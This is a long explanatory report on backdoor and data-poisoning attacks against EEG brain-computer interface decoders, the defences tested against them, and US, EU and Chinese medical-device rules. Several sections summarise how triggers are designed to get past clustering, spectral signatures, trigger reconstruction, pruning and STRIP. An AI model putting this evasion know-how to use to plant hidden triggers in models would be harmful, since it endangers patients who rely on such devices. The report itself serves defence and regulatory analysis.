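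Regulators can act before anyone is known to have been hurt and without an estimate of how likely harm is. In June 2019, the FDA and Medtronic warned that someone nearby could use radio signals to change the settings of certain insulin pumps. They recommended replacing older models, although they had no confirmed case of patient harm. Under the FDA's current guidance, a manufacturer may also assume the worst case and design controls for it before a device goes on sale. For an EEG wheelchair, that would mean assuming that a wrong command will reach the motors when the chair is at the top of the stairs, and providing a way to stop the chair that doesn't depend on the decoder.

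## Which technical defences have been tested, and what do they stop?

A developer can look for signs of poisoning in the training data, in the trained decoder, or in the signal that reaches the decoder during use. Most of these methods come from image recognition, and researchers have tried only some of them on poisoned EEG. Several security measures published for EEG interfaces address evasion or forged signals rather than poisoning.

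| Defence | Where it acts | Attacks used in published tests |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering, spectral signatures | Training data | Poisoned images; one EEG attack reportedly gets past existing backdoor defences |
| Trigger reconstruction | Decoder | The same |
| Pruning | Decoder | Poisoned EEG, with the trigger known to the defender |
| Fine-tuning on trusted data | Decoder | Poisoned EEG |
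| Filtering and artifact removal | Live signal | Poisoned EEG |
| Blending test (STRIP) | Live signal | Poisoned images |
| Channel-mixing check | Live signal | Forged and noisy EEG, no poisoning |
| Robust aggregation | Federated training | Poisoned medical images; wrong labels and altered features in EEG |
| Adversarial training | Training procedure | Evasion of EEG decoders |

### Filtering the training data

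The simplest filter removes outliers, such as trials with very high voltages. It catches loose electrodes and crude tampering, but it misses a pulse only 1% as high as the signal's typical variation, because the voltage stays well within the normal range.

Activation clustering uses the decoder's internal values instead. The developer trains a decoder on all the data, including any poisoned trials, and records each trial's activations in the last layer before the output. These numbers summarise the features the network extracted from the trial. The developer then sorts all the trials with one label, such as "right hand", into two groups by similarity. The network uses a brain rhythm to label genuine trials "right hand" and the pulse to label poisoned ones, so the poisoned trials should form a small group of their own, which the developer can remove.

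Clustering works only if poisoned and clean trials with the same label produce different activations, an assumption stated explicitly in *Temporal Poisoning* (2026), a study of backdoors in spiking neural networks. An attacker can choose a trigger that reduces this difference. In the image experiments of *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021), the trigger altered an image's frequencies instead of adding a visible patch, and clustering failed to find two separate groups. With pooled EEG, the method could also find two groups unrelated to poisoning, such as recordings from two kinds of amplifier.

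Spectral signatures start from the same activations. The developer calculates the direction v along which the trials differ most and gives each trial the score

s = ((h − h̄) · v)²,

where h stands for the trial's activations and h̄ for their average. The trials with the highest scores are the suspects. Here the assumption is that poison causes the largest differences. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) tested this on four image datasets with 1% of the images poisoned, and the scores did not clearly separate poisoned images from clean ones. EEG may be harder still, because the largest differences in a pooled dataset are often between people, and the highest scores might simply go to one unusual patient.

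*Professor X* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on EEG that was designed more deliberately to avoid both assumptions. It uses real EEG as the trigger, blending the strength of certain frequencies from one recording into other trials of the same class. Every poisoned trial keeps its correct label and contains no artificial wave, so a developer who checks the labels will find nothing wrong. The tests covered recordings of emotions, motor imagery and the phases of epileptic seizures.

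Liu and colleagues report that their attack easily bypasses existing defences such as spectral signatures, trigger reconstruction, STRIP and pruning. They designed the attack and had little reason to adapt the defences to EEG, so their report is better evidence that untuned defences can fail than that such defences cannot work. They also note that the pulse Meng and colleagues used visibly changes the EEG's spectrum. A developer who compared spectra would therefore have a fair chance of finding the pulse, but a much smaller chance of finding a trigger made from real EEG.

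### False alarms and unusual patients

Any filter also flags some clean trials. Suppose a hypothetical dataset holds 10,000 trials, of which 100 (1%) are poisoned. A detector catches 90% of the poisoned trials and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

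The filter flags 585 trials, of which 90 (about 15%) are poisoned, and leaves 10 poisoned trials in the data. It is unknown whether ten are enough for a backdoor. In their preprint, Meng and colleagues poisoned about 58 trials at the lowest rate they tested on P300 data. But an attacker who expects the filter can poison more trials.

Deleting all 585 trials removes less than 6% of the data, but the loss may fall mostly on a few people. Suppose 50 people supplied 200 trials each, and five of them have unusual EEG because of a stroke or an old skull injury. If the detector flags 2% of the clean trials from the other 45 people and 32% from these five, it still flags only 5% of clean trials overall. The five patients lose nearly a third of their recordings, and the decoder learns less about people like them, who may well be the people a medical device is meant for.

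The same detector is more useful if the developer compares how many trials it flags for each contributor. If all 100 poisoned trials came from one of the 50 contributors, and the false alarms were evenly spread, the detector would flag about 95 of that person's 200 trials and about 10 of everyone else's. The developer could then set aside the whole contribution and check where it came from. The five unusual patients in the previous example would also stand out, with about 64 flagged trials each, so a person would have to look at the recordings before excluding anyone.

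An attacker can defeat the comparison between contributors by spreading the poisoned trials among them. If two trials from each of 50 contributors were poisoned, nobody's total would stand out. The attacker would need control over many contributors' data, or over the dataset after collection. In the experiments by Meng and colleagues, by contrast, all the poisoned trials in each run came from a single person.

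### Reconstructing the trigger

A developer who receives a finished decoder may have no access to its training data. Neural Cleanse, a widely used method from image recognition, examines the decoder instead. For each class, the developer calculates the smallest change that makes the decoder assign inputs from all the other classes to that class. This change is normally large, but if the decoder has a shortcut to "right hand", the change for that class will be much smaller than for the others and may resemble the trigger.

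The method uses an anomaly index to define "much smaller". The index is the distance between a class's value and the median of all classes, divided by 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation (the typical distance from the median). An index above 2 marks the class as suspicious.

This calculation can't work for a decoder with only two classes, and many EEG decoders have only two. Suppose the smallest changes measure 10 for "target" and 100 for "non-target". The median is 55 and both values are 45 away from it, so the typical distance is also 45. Both classes get an index of 1/1.4826, or 0.67. Any two different numbers give the same result, so the index can't show that one is suspiciously small. A developer would need to have other decoders known to be clean and compare this one with them.

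The method can raise false alarms even when a model has many classes. In *Imperceptible Sample-Specific Backdoor to DNN with Denoising Autoencoder* (2023), an unpoisoned face-recognition model had an index above 2, so the method wrongly classified it as backdoored.

The developer also has to decide what kinds of trigger to search for. In *Temporal Poisoning*, which used data that change over time, one version of Neural Cleanse copied a single pattern to every time step, so it could find only triggers that stay constant. Searching EEG data for a steady voltage when the trigger is a pulse would be the same mistake. A search for an added wave could also miss a backdoor that responds to a filter, because a filter changes different trials in different ways. The search pattern need not match the trigger exactly, though, because EEG backdoors tolerate moderate changes to a pulse.

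### Pruning the decoder

Developers who suspect a backdoor can try to remove it by fine-pruning. They run trusted clean trials through the decoder, remove the least active neurons and briefly retrain the rest to recover lost accuracy. The method depends on the backdoor using neurons that are mostly inactive on clean data, so an attacker can get around it by making the trigger use the same neurons as ordinary decoding. In the frequency-trigger experiments on images, the backdoor survived until pruning had also badly damaged accuracy on clean data.

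*Multi-Scale Shapley Adaptation Pruning*, published online in October 2025, describes a more elaborate method for EEG. Li, Yang and colleagues measure how much each part of a network contributes to the attack before deciding what to remove.

One pruning defence chooses which neurons to remove using the Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing a joint result fairly among the participants. Suppose a network has two groups of neurons, A and B. The trigger succeeds 5% of the time with both removed, 60% with only A in place, 15% with only B, and 90% with both. Adding A raises success by 55 points if B is absent and by 75 if B is present, so A's value is the average, 65. Adding B raises it by 10 or 30 points, so B's value is 20. The two values add up to 85, the full difference between 5% and 90%. A is the better candidate for pruning because it contributes more to the trigger's success.

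An exact calculation for every neuron would take too long, since 100 neurons form about 10³⁰ combinations. Li and colleagues therefore divide the network into 4 large regions and 16 smaller ones. They multiply the two regional values by each connection's weight, remove the connections with the highest results and retrain the rest. If the attack success rate is still too high or the clean accuracy too low, they remove more connections and retrain again.

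The tests used four convolutional networks and three motor-imagery datasets, recorded from one, five and seven people. The results for EEGNet on the one-person dataset, in percent, were as follows.

| | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 90 | 92 |
| Fine-tuning | 84 | 63 |
| Fine-pruning | 56 | 49 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 72 | 40 |
| Gradient-based pruning | 80 | 38 |
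| Shapley pruning | 86 | 7 |

Across all networks and datasets, Shapley pruning lowered the attack success rate from above 90% to between 5% and 9%. Clean accuracy fell by about five percentage points on average. The largest drop was almost 17 points, for a shallow network on the one-person dataset, and a drop that large could make a device useless to its owner.

Besides the narrow pulse, the researchers tried a patch-like trigger and one placed in the EEG's frequencies, and they varied the share of poisoned data. Pruning left more of the backdoor in place when more data was poisoned. Attack success after pruning was between 5% and 12% with 5% or 10% of the data poisoned, but with 20% poisoned it reached 29% for one combination of network and trigger.

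These results are strong, but the method needs trials that contain the trigger, because Li and colleagues calculate the Shapley values from how often the trigger succeeds. A developer would usually lack such trials, and one who has them has already found the backdoor. The method could repair a known backdoor, or be used after the trigger has been successfully reconstructed, but it can't reveal whether a downloaded decoder is poisoned.

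The comparison with other methods is also uneven, because fine-tuning and fine-pruning need only clean data and so used less information. Fine-pruning left clean accuracy between 46% and 60% on the two datasets with two classes, which is close to chance. Its attack success rate of around 50% is therefore weak evidence about the backdoor, since a decoder guessing at random would also output the attacker's class about half the time. Fine-tuning lowered one network's clean accuracy by 27 points, a surprisingly large loss for retraining on clean data, and better settings might have improved the results of both methods.

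Two of the paper's results tables also give different attack success rates for EEGNet before pruning, 92% and 74%, although both give 6.89% after pruning and appear to describe the same setting. The improvement is large either way. A more important gap is the lack of a clear test on new people. The one-person dataset can't provide one, and Li and colleagues warn that defences may do worse on new users.

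Fine-tuning on trusted data alone is the easiest option because developers often do it anyway, but it also left much of the backdoor in place, and attacks still succeeded 46% to 76% of the time.

### Checking the live signal

A device can also check for the trigger during use. In tests by Meng and colleagues, ordinary signal cleaning rarely removed the pulse that served as the trigger. Attackers can also easily design a trigger to get past a fixed filter. Liu and colleagues, for example, spread theirs over separate frequencies so that filtering out one band would leave the rest.

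STRIP, another method from image recognition, tests whether an input dominates the decoder's decision. The software blends the incoming trial with many clean ones and classifies each blend. A normal trial loses its influence when mixed with others, so the answers vary. A trigger keeps forcing the same answer. The method measures the variation by entropy,

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the probability the decoder gives to each class. If a blend produces 60% "right" and 40% "left", its entropy is 0.97. If it produces 95% and 5%, the entropy is only 0.29. A consistently low value over many blends suggests a trigger.

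This defence works only if the trigger survives the blending. Averaging two EEG trials halves the height of a pulse that appears in only one of them, which may leave it too weak to activate the backdoor. An attacker can also evade the defence by training the backdoor to choose the target class by a narrow margin. *Under-confidence Backdoors Are Resilient and Stealthy Backdoors* (2022) applies this method to images and argues that it also defeats trigger reconstruction and fine-pruning, since both rely on a backdoor having a strong effect.

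A different kind of check protects the link between the headset and the computer. In *A Cybersecure P300-Based Brain-to-Computer Interface against Noise-Based and Fake P300 Cyberattacks*, Mezzina, Annese and De Venuto (2021) first confirmed that five versions of a support vector machine could not recognise forged trials. When they replaced 400 of each person's 1,440 test trials with noisy or synthetic ones, average accuracy fell by 3% to 7%, depending on the type of forgery.

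Their solution relies on a secret that the headset and the computer share. Both run the same random-number generator from the same starting value, so both know which four channels it selects at each step. Call the signals on two of them a and b. The headset sends b unchanged, and uses two other channels to send

x = ab/(a + b) and y = ab/(a − b).

The computer can then recalculate b from x and y, because 1/b is the average of 1/x and 1/y. If a is 6 and b is 3, the headset sends x = 2 and y = 6. The average of 1/2 and 1/6 is 1/3, so the computer gets 3 again and accepts the trial. Someone who inserts a forged trial without knowing which channels to combine will almost certainly produce a mismatch.

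In a simulation, the check rejected 99.996% of 144 million forged trials and let 6,112 through. It added less than a millisecond to the processing time. The EEG came from five healthy men, but that hardly affects this result because the check depends on arithmetic, not on what the brain signal looks like.

The check cannot detect a trigger that enters the signal before the headset mixes the channels. The computer would accept a pulse sent by radio into the electrodes as genuine, and would do the same with a trigger made from the patient's own blinks. The check also does not protect against a decoder trained on poisoned recordings, and Mezzina and colleagues did not test such a decoder. It would help only against an attacker who inserts the trigger into the wireless link.

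The system treats every rejected trial as containing no P300, which prevents a forged letter but also loses the genuine response that the forgery replaced. Recall, the share of real P300 responses that the speller detects, fell by about 11% compared with normal use. An attacker who can no longer choose a letter could still block the speller by sending enough forgeries. Any run-time check that only discards suspicious signals has the same weakness.

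### Limiting one site's influence

In federated training, the server receives parameters instead of recordings, so the defences above mostly have to run at the sites. The server can, however, change how it combines the sites' updates.

Suppose five sites send the values 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 6.0 for one parameter, and the last site is malicious. The ordinary average is 2.0, twice the honest sites' average. The median is 1.0, and a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging, is 1.03. Both methods remove most of the malicious site's influence without anyone having to identify the site.

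Rules such as the median assume that most sites are honest and that honest sites send similar values. If honest sites sent 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4 because their patients differ, an attacker could send 1.8 and pass as another unusual site. The median would also give little weight to the honest site at 0.2, perhaps the only one with stroke patients. So a rule that limits attackers can again make the decoder worse for people with uncommon signals.

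In medical-imaging experiments, such rules stopped backdoors on some datasets but not on others. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested their reputation-based EEG defence only against attacks without a trigger.

*SAFE*, a federated method for EEG interfaces published in January 2026, has no such rule. Its server takes an ordinary average, weighted by each participant's number of trials. If participants report that number themselves, a malicious one could gain more influence by overstating it. "Secure" in the method's full title refers to protecting privacy and resisting evasion attacks.

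### Why adversarial training doesn't stop backdoors

*SAFE* protects against evasion mainly through adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the decoder during training and teaches it to resist. In mathematical terms, training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average of

max L(f(X + δ; θ), y), with every value of δ between −ε and ε.

The disturbance δ is the most harmful one within the limit ε, and y is the label in the training data. For each trial, the software finds and adds a disturbance that increases the error, then adjusts θ until the decoder returns the right label despite the disturbance.

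*SAFE* approximates the worst disturbance with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step. It also disturbs the decoder's parameters during training, so that small changes to them do less damage. It normalises each batch of trials separately to reduce the differences between people. The researchers compared it with 14 other methods on five datasets, and report higher accuracy both on clean EEG and under attack. All five attacks altered the input to a decoder that had already been trained, so the comparison did not test *SAFE* against a participant who poisons the training.

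The results may not carry over to backdoors, because adversarial training treats the labels as correct. A poisoned trial carries the attacker's label, so the decoder learns to return that label even when the trial is slightly disturbed. This could make the backdoor more tolerant of noise. In federated training, a malicious participant runs the training software and could skip the defence.

Adversarial training might help in one way. If the software happened to add something like the trigger to a clean left-hand trial, the decoder would learn to answer "left hand" despite the trigger. That can happen only if the trigger lies within the limit ε, and even then a search for the most harmful disturbance may never come close to the trigger. A narrow pulse can rise well above the limit because it is brief. Raising ε to cover it would mean training on much noisier EEG, which would probably reduce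 accuracy on clean trials.

A low error rate under evasion attacks can also be misleading simply because stronger attacks were left out of the results. *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure*, published in June 2026, proposes a small convolutional network as a more robust decoder. It describes two evasion attacks, the fast gradient sign method and a stronger version that takes many small steps, but reports results only for the first. The paper lists adversarial training as future work.

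The network's accuracy was 88.21% on clean data and 73.02% after an attack, but the same table gives 100%, 99.99% and 99.94% for attacks of increasing strength. An attack should not make a decoder more accurate than it is on clean data. The researchers acknowledge that the figures look unusually strong and attribute them partly to averaging ten models. Each model had trained on a different nine tenths of the data. If the test reused the same trials, nine of the ten models had already seen each trial with its correct label, which could explain the near-perfect scores better than resistance to attack.

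## What do United States regulators ask of a manufacturer?

US law requires the manufacturer of an internet-capable medical device to plan for security flaws, but the official documents that mention poisoned training data are only recommendations. In its guidance documents, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses "should" for recommendations, not requirements. A manufacturer may choose another approach that satisfies the law.

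### Routes to market

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes. A new type of device automatically starts in class III, the strictest, whatever its risk. The manufacturer then needs premarket approval, which requires showing that the device is safe and effective, usually with clinical studies.

Manufacturers also have two easier routes. Under section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a manufacturer can get clearance by showing that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. If there is no suitable device for comparison, the manufacturer can use a De Novo request to ask the FDA to create a new device type in class I or II. Later manufacturers can then use the first device as the comparison in their own 510(k) submissions.

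Comparing a device with an older one may not raise the question of poisoning. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), an FDA draft guidance, states that a device with a trained model can be equivalent to one without if both have the same intended use and the model raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. The older device has no training data to poison, so a reviewer has nothing to compare on this point. A reviewer could still decide that a trained decoder raises different questions.

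### The IpsiHand

Neurolutions submitted a De Novo request for the IpsiHand, its EEG-driven hand brace for stroke patients, on 23 July 2020, and the FDA granted it on 23 April 2021. The classification order in the Federal Register (2023) put the device in class II as an "EEG-driven upper extremity powered exerciser", available only on prescription. The FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* database lists no other manufacturer for this device type.

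The order sets special controls that apply to Neurolutions and anyone who later sells a device of the same type. Clinical testing must show that the device can translate the EEG signal into the intended motion and record any adverse events. The manufacturer must also verify and validate the software and analyse its hazards. The remaining controls cover electrical, battery and wireless safety, materials that touch the skin, cleaning and labelling.

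A poisoned decoder could cause two of the harms the FDA identified as risks: ineffective treatment that lets the patient's condition worsen, and unintended motion that injures the patient. The FDA's order relies on software verification, validation and hazard analysis to reduce the risk of unintended motion. A backdoored decoder could pass the clinical test because the patients in it would be unlikely to produce the trigger. The order doesn't mention cybersecurity, so whether the hazard analysis considers poisoning depends on the manufacturer and the reviewer.

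The FDA sometimes makes security a special control. Innolitics' *Portable Neuromodulation Stimulator (PoNS)* (2026) reproduces the rule for another neurological device. The device's software documentation must include a general assessment of how threats and vulnerabilities would affect the device and its users, but the rule doesn't require any particular test.

### When a headset is not a medical device

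US law defines a medical device largely by its intended use, such as diagnosing or treating a disease. A company can therefore stay outside the device rules if it sells an EEG headband for relaxation, but not if it sells the same hardware to detect seizures. The FDA also has a policy of not applying device rules to low-risk products sold with only general wellness claims. Zhu, Zhao and Li warn in *Paradigm Shift in Global Governance of Medical Brain-Computer Interface* that BCI companies may avoid regulation by declaring a non-medical purpose.

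A wellness company can collect tens of thousands of hours of EEG from its customers without meeting the security duties of a medical device manufacturer. If a manufacturer later trains a medical decoder on those recordings, the decoder falls under device law, but the wellness company may never have had to protect the recordings to that standard. The manufacturer would then have to check for poisoning in data it had no part in collecting.

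### Section 524B

Since 29 March 2023, section 524B of the same Act has set binding security requirements for "cyber devices". *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, in the U.S. Code, defines a cyber device as one that contains software the manufacturer has validated, installed or authorised, can connect to the internet, and has technological features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. A hospital doesn't exempt an EEG system from the law by keeping it offline, because the definition depends on the system's ability to connect.

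The manufacturer of a cyber device must do the following:

- submit a plan to find and address security flaws after the device goes on sale, including a procedure for coordinated disclosure of flaws that others discover
- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure, and provide updates, on a regular cycle for known unacceptable flaws and as soon as possible for critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks
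- give the FDA a software bill of materials, which lists the commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components in the device

The duties in section 524B apply to 510(k) submissions, De Novo requests and premarket approval applications, among others. They don't apply to applications for permission to run a clinical study, and many EEG interfaces are still at that stage. They also don't apply to the IpsiHand's De Novo request, which was submitted before they took effect. They would apply if Neurolutions submitted a new 510(k) for a changed version that met the definition of a cyber device.

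A backdoor in a decoder could reasonably count as a vulnerability, though the statute doesn't mention training data or trained models. The duty to provide updates would then be harder to meet than for an ordinary software flaw, which a programmer can often fix in a day. To fix a backdoored decoder, the manufacturer would have to find the poisoned trials and retrain, or return to an older decoder it had reason to trust. It can do neither quickly unless it has kept the recordings and earlier versions.

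The software bill of materials helps even less. It would list a signal-processing library the developer used, but the law doesn't require it to list the EEG datasets used for training. A downloaded pretrained network is a borderline case because it could count as either software or the product of data. If the manufacturer omits the network, the FDA may not learn from the list that an outsider trained part of the decoder.

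### The February 2026 guidance

The FDA's current cybersecurity guidance, which it lists as final, is dated 3 February 2026 and replaces a version from June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance to align with quality management* (2026), the agency issued it as "Level 2" guidance, a category for minor policy changes and technical clarifications. The FDA revised it mainly to match a new quality management rule that had taken effect the day before.

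The quality management rule is binding, unlike the guidance. It incorporates the international standard ISO 13485, which requires a manufacturer to manage risks, validate software and make sure that its suppliers meet its requirements. A manufacturer that pays a contractor to record or label EEG would have to control that work. It is less clear how the supplier requirement applies to a free public dataset, whose publisher has no contract with the manufacturer.

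The FDA generally doesn't assess compliance with its quality rules when it reviews a 510(k) submission, though it may look at some details. An inspector might therefore discover poor control of training data only after patients have started using the device.

The guidance adds recommendations about what to submit. It covers devices with software even if they have no network connection, and devices with greater security risk should have more documentation. For example, the FDA says a thermometer needs little security analysis on its own but much more if another device acts on its readings. By the same reasoning, an EEG decoder that moves a patient's hand needs more analysis than one that only marks segments for a clinician to read.

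The FDA's most relevant recommendation for poisoning is that a manufacturer write a threat model, which describes how someone could attack the whole system, including through the supply chain, manufacturing, deployment and updates. The model should state its assumptions, and the FDA recommends assuming that an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter, drop or replay data. A careful manufacturer would count public datasets and pretrained networks as part of the supply chain. But the FDA's detailed advice on third-party components concerns software, so a manufacturer could follow it and still overlook those datasets and networks.

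For each software component, the manufacturer should state whether the supplier still maintains it, when support will end and which vulnerabilities are known. Public catalogues list many of these vulnerabilities. No similar catalogue of poisoned EEG datasets seems to exist, so even a manufacturer that listed every dataset would have nowhere obvious to check them.

### Data poisoning in the draft AI guidance

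The FDA addresses poisoning much more directly in its draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, published on 7 January 2025. It lists data poisoning first among the AI risks and describes it as deliberately injecting "inauthentic or maliciously modified data". It covers backdoors separately, under model bias, as a way for an attacker to trigger biased behaviour later by tampering with training. Under performance drift, the FDA warns that an attacker could shift the input data slightly over time, which resembles the gradual poisoning of a patient's calibration data.

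The draft was apparently not yet final in 2026, when the law firm Hogan Lovells called it a draft in *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*. Each page is marked "Not for Implementation", and even a final version would only make recommendations.

Under the draft, a manufacturer should explain why its security tests suit the risks of its model. The tests should include at least fuzz testing, in which software feeds the device malformed inputs to see whether it crashes or malfunctions, and penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in as an attacker would.

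Neither fuzz testing nor penetration testing is designed to find a backdoor. A fuzz test could catch the kind of malformed file header that IOActive used to crash EEG programs. But a backdoored decoder keeps running and returns an ordinary label such as "right hand", and a random input has no correct label to compare it with. Penetration testers could look for a backdoor, but they usually attack the finished device from outside, and the poisoning happened before the device existed.

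The FDA also suggests controls for manufacturers to consider, some against data poisoning and others against forged data that cause overfitting or bias. These controls would probably differ greatly in how well they work against poisoned EEG.

| Suggested control | Likely effect on poisoned EEG |
|---|---|
| Cryptographic hashes | Reveal later changes to a file, but not poison that was already in it |
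| Anomaly detection | Can catch crude poisoning; may miss subtle triggers and flag unusual patients |
| Adversarial training | Protects mainly against evasion |
| Differential privacy | Limits the influence of each trial, usually at some cost in accuracy |
| Secure multi-party computation | Keeps each site's recordings private, which also makes them harder to inspect |
| Watermarking | Helps prove who owns a model, not whether it is clean |
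| Performance monitoring | Can catch a general decline, but probably not a rare trigger |

A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters even one value. Checking it would reveal whether a dataset was altered between download and training. But the hash would still match if the publisher had poisoned the dataset before calculating it.

Differential privacy limits how much any one trial can affect the trained decoder. In its basic form, adding or removing one trial can change the probability of any training result by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger protection. For k trials, the limit is e^(kε). With ε = 0.1, one trial can change a probability by up to about 11%, but 58 trials, roughly the number that Jiang and colleagues poisoned in one motor-imagery experiment, could change it by a factor of up to e^5.8, or about 330. The formal guarantee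 then offers very little protection against a backdoor, although the method may work better in practice. Stronger protection requires more noise in training, which can reduce the already limited accuracy of EEG decoders. The FDA asks manufacturers to explain how they handle this trade-off.

### What performance testing would catch

The draft's recommendations are more demanding for ordinary performance tests than for security tests. A manufacturer should test the model on independent data kept hidden from its developers. It should also report results by patient group, clinical site and recording equipment, and explain any difference between the tested model and the released one.

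If a developer sets aside a random fifth of a poisoned dataset for testing, some poisoned trials end up in the test set with the attacker's label. The decoder is marked correct each time it gives that label, so the backdoor slightly raises the test score. Testing on clean, independent data removes this false credit, but it still won't reveal the backdoor because those data don't contain the trigger.

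The FDA recommends that manufacturers compare a model's results across sites, because a model can learn accidental features of its training data, such as a mark left by the site where most of the sick patients were recorded. These comparisons could also reveal crude poisoning that affected one hospital's patients more than others.

### Retraining after authorisation

A manufacturer that retrains its decoder after authorisation changes the device. If the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, a cleared device normally needs a new 510(k). Under section 515C of the Act, which is binding law, the FDA can authorise a predetermined change control plan, which lets the manufacturer make specified changes without a new submission. The agency's non-binding guidance recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and release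 them, and assess their benefits and risks.

Suppose a plan lets a manufacturer retrain its decoder twice a year on users' sessions and release any new version that scores at least 72% balanced accuracy on a fixed test set. The current decoder scores 76%. An attacker adds poisoned trials to the stored sessions, and the next version scores 75%. The manufacturer follows the plan and sends the backdoored decoder to every user without the FDA reviewing it first.

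The poisoned recordings may not exist yet when the FDA authorises the plan, so the agency can review only the manufacturer's procedure for accepting future data. An accuracy threshold offers weak protection against backdoors. The plan could also limit how much data one user contributes, and require the manufacturer to check each batch and keep the previous decoder ready in case the new one is faulty.

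If the FDA reviewed the procedure for calibrating a decoder to each patient as part of the original device, a new calibration session probably isn't a change to the device. Predetermined change control plans can cover changes that differ between patients as well as updates for everyone. An attack through an individual patient's update would normally reach fewer people, but it may go unnoticed if nobody compares that patient's decoder with others.

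A recommendation can become almost a requirement once it is part of an authorised plan. If the plan includes a backdoor test before each release, a manufacturer that skips the test has departed from the plan and can no longer rely on it to avoid a new submission.

### The guidance on implanted interfaces

The FDA's guidance specifically on BCIs covers only implanted devices. Issued on 20 May 2021, it concerns implants that restore movement or sensation to people with paralysis or amputation, and it advises manufacturers on laboratory tests, animal tests and clinical studies. The agency calls the guidance its "initial thinking" on an emerging technology.

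Much of the advice, such as that on sterility, implanted leads and animal studies, is barely relevant to an EEG cap. Other parts would apply to any decoder, such as the recommendation that manufacturers describe their algorithms and use flow charts to show where the inputs come from and what the outputs control. However, such a chart describes the working device and doesn't necessarily show where the training data came from.

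The FDA's guidance on implanted brain-computer interfaces excludes non-implanted ones because their regulatory considerations may differ with their technology, purpose and patients. Under a note added to the guidance, implants should generally meet the higher of the agency's two levels of software documentation. The guidance sets no level for scalp EEG, so the level depends on each device's risk.

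The FDA refers manufacturers seeking advice on non-implanted interfaces to its Q-Submission process, in which a company asks for feedback before it applies. This could help a manufacturer that is unsure how to test for poisoning. But the FDA generally keeps the exchange confidential, so its answer to one company doesn't give others a public rule to follow.

### Does any of this require a test for backdoors?

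Neither section 524B nor the IpsiHand's special controls require a test for backdoors, and guidance can't impose one. The binding quality rule requires risk management and software validation but lets the manufacturer decide which tests its decoder needs. In its draft AI guidance, the FDA recommends that manufacturers consider backdoors but doesn't ask for a test designed to find them.

The FDA could still ask for such a test in an individual review. Section 524B requires the manufacturer of a cyber device to submit the information the agency requires to ensure that the device meets the security requirements. A reviewer could therefore ask for evidence about backdoors in a decoder trained on public recordings.

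Hogan Lovells, a law firm that advises manufacturers, reports a "dramatic increase" in the FDA's security questions about AI devices, including questions about data poisoning. It says some of these questions concern products that don't connect to the internet. The firm gives no figures, so this is an informed impression more than a measurement. It also points to CR515:2025, a report from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation that the FDA has recognised. CR515 describes 15 types of threat to machine-learning devices, including poisoning that introduces backdoors. Because the FDA recognises the report, manufacturers can cite it in a submission, but they don't have to follow it.

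The FDA could make backdoor testing a general requirement by issuing a regulation under section 524B, or by making the test a special control when it classifies a new type of EEG device, such as an EEG-controlled wheelchair. Either step would need a reliable test, and none of the methods tried so far is reliable enough. Requiring a backdoor test today could therefore give manufacturers a certificate without protecting patients much.

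## What do the rules of the European Union and China require?

European Union law will require many medical EEG devices to be protected against data poisoning, but not before August 2028. The requirement comes from the AI Act of 2024 and applies only to "high-risk" systems. Whether a medical device is high-risk depends mainly on the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) of 2017. China also regulates EEG interfaces as medical devices, but its device rules seem less specific about tampering with training data.

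### How the MDR classifies EEG software

The MDR applies to products that a manufacturer intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing a disease or compensating for a disability. It sorts these devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. For most class I devices, the manufacturer itself declares that the device meets the law. From class IIa upwards, a notified body must carry out an assessment before the device goes on sale. Notified bodies are organisations, often private companies, that national authorities designate for this work.

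Under Rule 11 of the MDR, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors physiological processes is also in class IIa, or in IIb if a change in what it monitors could mean immediate danger. All other software is in class I. Software that drives another device is in the same class as that device.

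A seizure detector is therefore at least class IIa, and arguably higher, because a prolonged seizure can damage the brain. Software that tests whether an unresponsive patient is aware might belong in class III, because its result could influence a decision to withdraw life support.

Spellers and wheelchairs are harder to classify. A speller compensates for a disability, but the letters it types aren't meant to inform a diagnosis or treatment, so a manufacturer could argue for class I. A regulator could reply that the decoder monitors a physiological process, which would put it in class IIa. Powered wheelchairs are generally in class I, and a decoder that only steers one might be too. According to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Automatiserede fortolkninger af EEG-signaler* (2026), a report on a Danish EEG start-up, almost all medical device software is in class IIa or higher because it usually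 has a diagnostic or therapeutic purpose. A speller may not have such a purpose.

### When the AI Act makes a device high-risk

Article 6(1) of the AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and the device needs an assessment by a third party such as a notified body. A safety component includes any part whose failure would endanger someone's health. The decoder in an EEG-driven hand brace would probably qualify.

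This route makes a class IIa seizure detector high-risk but excludes class I devices. If EEG wheelchairs fell into class I, the duty to guard against poisoning would not apply to their decoders, even though a wrong command could send the user down a flight of stairs.

Annex III of the Act lists other uses that are high-risk whether or not the product is a medical device. One is emotion recognition, which the Act defines as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data. Read literally, this definition could cover a decoder that infers the intention to move the right hand. The Act's examples are all emotions, such as happiness and anger, so a court might well reject this reading.

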